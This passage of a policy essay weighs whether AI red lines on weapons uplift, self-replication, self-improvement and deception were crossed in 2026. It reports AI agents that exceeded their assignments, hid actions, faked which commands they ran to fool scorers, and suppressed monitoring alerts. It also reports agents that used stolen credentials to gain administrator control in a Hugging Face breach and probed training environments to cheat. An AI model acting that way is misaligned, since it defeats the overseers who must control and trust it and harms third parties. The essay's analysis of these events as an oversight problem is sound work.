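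The evidence about experts suggests the opposite. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. "Significantly uplift" is very close to the Beijing phrase "substantially increase the ability of actors", and the scientists didn't limit "actors" to amateurs. On a literal reading, Anthropic has described its own model crossing that red line.

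This evidence is limited because it is one company's judgement and because well-resourced groups need a chatbot least. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites similar self-assessments from 2025, in which Anthropic rated its newest models as medium risk for biological misuse and OpenAI rated its own as high risk. These ratings show that the companies are worried, but they don't measure how much the models helped anyone. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could be used for weapons, but making a virus isn't the same as making a weapon, and the office gives no details of the work.

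### Replication and improvement: not shown

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models on the steps a system would need to take to copy itself and spread. During 2025 the leading models managed many of these steps in controlled settings, but the institute didn't find that any of them could reliably complete the whole process in the real world. The Global Call's organisers cite forecasts, gathered by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI might be able to replicate on its own as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. Late 2025 has passed without a demonstration of this ability.

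The July attack didn't provide an example of replication either. OpenAI's timeline includes stolen credentials and administrator access but no copying of a model. The nearest thing was a handover, which makes the agents harder to stop but isn't replication. Greenblatt describes how the agent that started the group passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, so the project continued without depending on the first agent.

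The red line on self-improvement is closer to being crossed. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, so it had the human approval and help that the Beijing wording requires. The figure also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Beijing wording covers what a system is "able" to do without human approval and help, and the figure is weak evidence of what Claude could do unsupervised.

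### Deception: not shown

The red line on deception covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other four red lines. METR examined roughly 1,300 agent records, and in at least 96 of them the agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. These cases were small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

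The agents targeted the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is only partly reassuring, because designers rely on scorers to learn what their models can do, so an agent that fools the scorer also fools the designers, whatever it was trying to achieve. But the agents succeeded only occasionally, and the line describes consistent success.

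METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) covers a wider set of cases. In 25 of them, an agent both exceeded its assignment and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. That finding may no longer hold. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

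Some people might also count GPT-6.1 Astra as a breach of the deception line. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught this disobedience, so OpenAI wasn't misled. A model that fully crossed the deception line would have passed those tests and been released. "Not shown" is therefore weaker evidence that this line hasn't been crossed than it is for the other four, because successful deception would leave no record.

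### What followed

The developers did respond to these events, and mostly by their own choice.

| Event | OpenAI's response | Legal penalty by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | Isolated the internal model, delayed its frontier training runs, tightened isolation and monitoring, let in outside investigators | None; California's lawsuit is pending |
| Entry into Australian public websites, June | Apologised in September; paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | None known |
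| Astra's Critical rating, September | Released the model with advanced hacking requests blocked | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, September | Shelved the planned release | None |

In the Australian case, OpenAI conceded that it should have reported its findings to the authorities sooner. It is setting up a group of independent Australian experts to recommend better ways of reporting incidents by the end of the year.

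Sanders and Casar claimed on 3 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken no "meaningful steps" to honour their promises to stop. That was an overstatement even then, because OpenAI had already held back training, and it later paused more. But OpenAI itself decided which work to stop, for how long, and when it was safe to resume. Its pauses are evidence that developers can stop without going out of business, but only very weak evidence that they would stop if a rival were about to overtake them.

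State governments acted before Congress. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the company misled the public about its precautions and is a public nuisance because its safeguards are inadequate. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

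Bonta also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). He called the attack one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger sum. An order requiring OpenAI to change its practices would matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every large laboratory has found.

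In California's case, Bonta has to show deception, unfair practices or a danger to the public, not that anyone crossed a red line. He could lose even if everyone agreed that the agents did what OpenAI says they did.

### Unenforced, or too late?

Supporters of red lines can say that 2026 shows what happens without enforcement. Nobody had a duty to look for a breach, report it or stop work, so the crossing of a line is little evidence of whether an enforced one would hold. They can also point to the warning signs. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed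 to act on several such signs. If OpenAI had been required to report the first unauthorised connection to a regulator with the power to halt the tests, the attack might well not have happened.

METR's list of incidents also supports this argument. The agents involved hadn't disabled monitoring, so METR concluded that routine checks would have caught every case if developers had applied them.

Supporters of a ban read the same dates differently. On 10 July an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials with the group, and by 12 July agents had administrator-level control of several groups of the company's computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm a week later, on 19 July. A regulator who relied on the developer's reports would have heard about the breach after it was over, and agents that tried to hide from people might not have triggered the alarm.

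The Venice scheme would also have missed this attack, because it requires a safety case only before deployment and OpenAI had no plans to deploy the model that led the attack. Governments could close this gap by also covering internal use, as Amodei proposes.

How much it matters that people respond late depends on how much harm the first breach does. Hugging Face survived, OpenAI isolated the model, and people learned from the incident. A red line against this kind of danger can still serve as a warning after someone crosses it, as long as crossing it forces people to stop. But a developer crosses the Global Call's termination line by building a system that people can't shut down, and if people discover this only when they try to shut it down, it is too late. So the case for relying on red lines is strongest when they are set well short of catastrophe, and the Beijing lines on cyberattacks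 and self-copying meet that condition better than most.

A few commentators think both sides are exaggerating. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that the agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists accepted a story that flattered the companies' products. Bonta, from a very different position, also blames OpenAI's culture and dismisses "science fiction fantasies". If they're right, ordinary security rules would have prevented the attack, and neither a treaty nor a ban is needed.

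They're right that OpenAI's containment was poor. But OpenAI also found that during training its agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had then rewarded the habit. A company facing lawsuits may prefer to describe its problem as one the whole industry shares. The Australian case is still evidence against Higgins's argument, because the model there was looking up a statistic. Better containment would have stopped it from reaching the website, but most customers want agents that can use the internet, so containment alone can't solve the problem.

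### A line on self-improvement as a ban in effect

Even if governments enforced all five Beijing lines, a developer could still try to build superintelligence, provided its systems attacked nobody, sought no power, misled no one and gave no help with weapons. Only the line on replication and improvement would directly restrict the attempt, and how much would depend on how strictly regulators read it.

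On the strict reading, the line covers any system able to build another "of similar or greater abilities" unaided, as IDAIS words it. A system that outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks would almost certainly outperform them at AI research, which is itself a cognitive task, and so could build another system at least as good as itself without their help. It would cross the line as soon as it existed, however it was developed and even if it never tried to build anything. The strict reading therefore comes very close to prohibiting superintelligence by definition.

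The strict line would also apply sooner than the Statement on Superintelligence. It would prohibit a system that could do everything a leading laboratory's research staff can do but was very bad at law, teaching and management. The statement would permit that system because it wouldn't be a superintelligence. The Beijing lines are also permanent, so scientists who signed them may have endorsed a tighter and more lasting limit than some of the statement's signatories wanted.

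A developer could try to avoid the red line by arguing that what a system is able to do depends on what it has access to. A system with no access to spare chips can't train a successor, however clever it is, so a superintelligence locked inside a data centre might comply. An inspector might have accepted this argument before July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated turned out not to be.

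The looser reading forbids only improvement that people haven't approved and helped with. Claude could then lead all of Anthropic's research instead of 26%, as long as people approved it. This would slow the work to the speed at which people can review it, but it wouldn't prohibit superintelligence. If Claude proposed 1,000 experiments a day and each took half an hour to review, the company would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days, which it could easily afford. At 100,000 experiments a day it would need more than 6,000, and it would be tempted to have people approve large batches unread. Requiring approval only for each new generation of models would cost almost nothing but would barely slow the work.

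Neither reading suits the red-lines campaign, which hopes to avoid a fight over superintelligence. A government that rejects a ban would probably also reject the strict line once it understood what the line meant, while accepting the loose line may commit a government to very little. A rule between the two has a better chance. It could adopt ControlAI's requirement of human approval at each stage and add that the people approving the work must understand it.

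Whether the middle rule would be enough depends on how superintelligence is most likely to arrive. If it comes from AI systems that build their successors with hardly any human involvement, the rule would block it. The jump in Anthropic's figure from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that at least one leading developer is moving in that direction, although leading a supervised project is very different from running a laboratory. If people could reach superintelligence by directing the research themselves, with AI doing more and more of the work under real supervision, the rule would only delay it. That delay might satisfy someone who wants time for safety research, but someone who thinks nobody will ever control a superintelligence would still need a ban.

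### Evidence that would change minds

A fuller investigation of the July attack would help most. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders should establish, after such an event, whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR's own investigation covered none of these, and METR says a complete one could take weeks or months. If investigators traced the behaviour to a few training choices and showed that changing them removed it, the case for enforceable lines would be much stronger. If the behaviour kept returning in different forms, supporters of a ban would have better evidence for their claim that no method of control is in sight.

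Regulators could also measure how much warning they get by having investigators record, for every serious incident, when an outsider with proper access would first have seen a breach and when the harm began. In the Hugging Face case the gap was about six weeks. If it stays that long as models improve, an inspectorate has time to act. If the gap shrinks to hours in the next few incidents, governments will have to set limits that apply before training, which red lines on behaviour can't do.

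Evaluating the argument about self-improvement requires a different number, which Anthropic could publish now. It knows how much of its research Claude leads, and it could also report how often the people supervising that research reject or substantially change Claude's proposals. A rate close to zero wouldn't prove that they had stopped paying attention, since the proposals might be good. Anthropic could check by slipping in flawed proposals and counting how many the supervisors caught. If they missed most of them, human approval would already be a formality, and the loose version of the red line would not be preventing anything.
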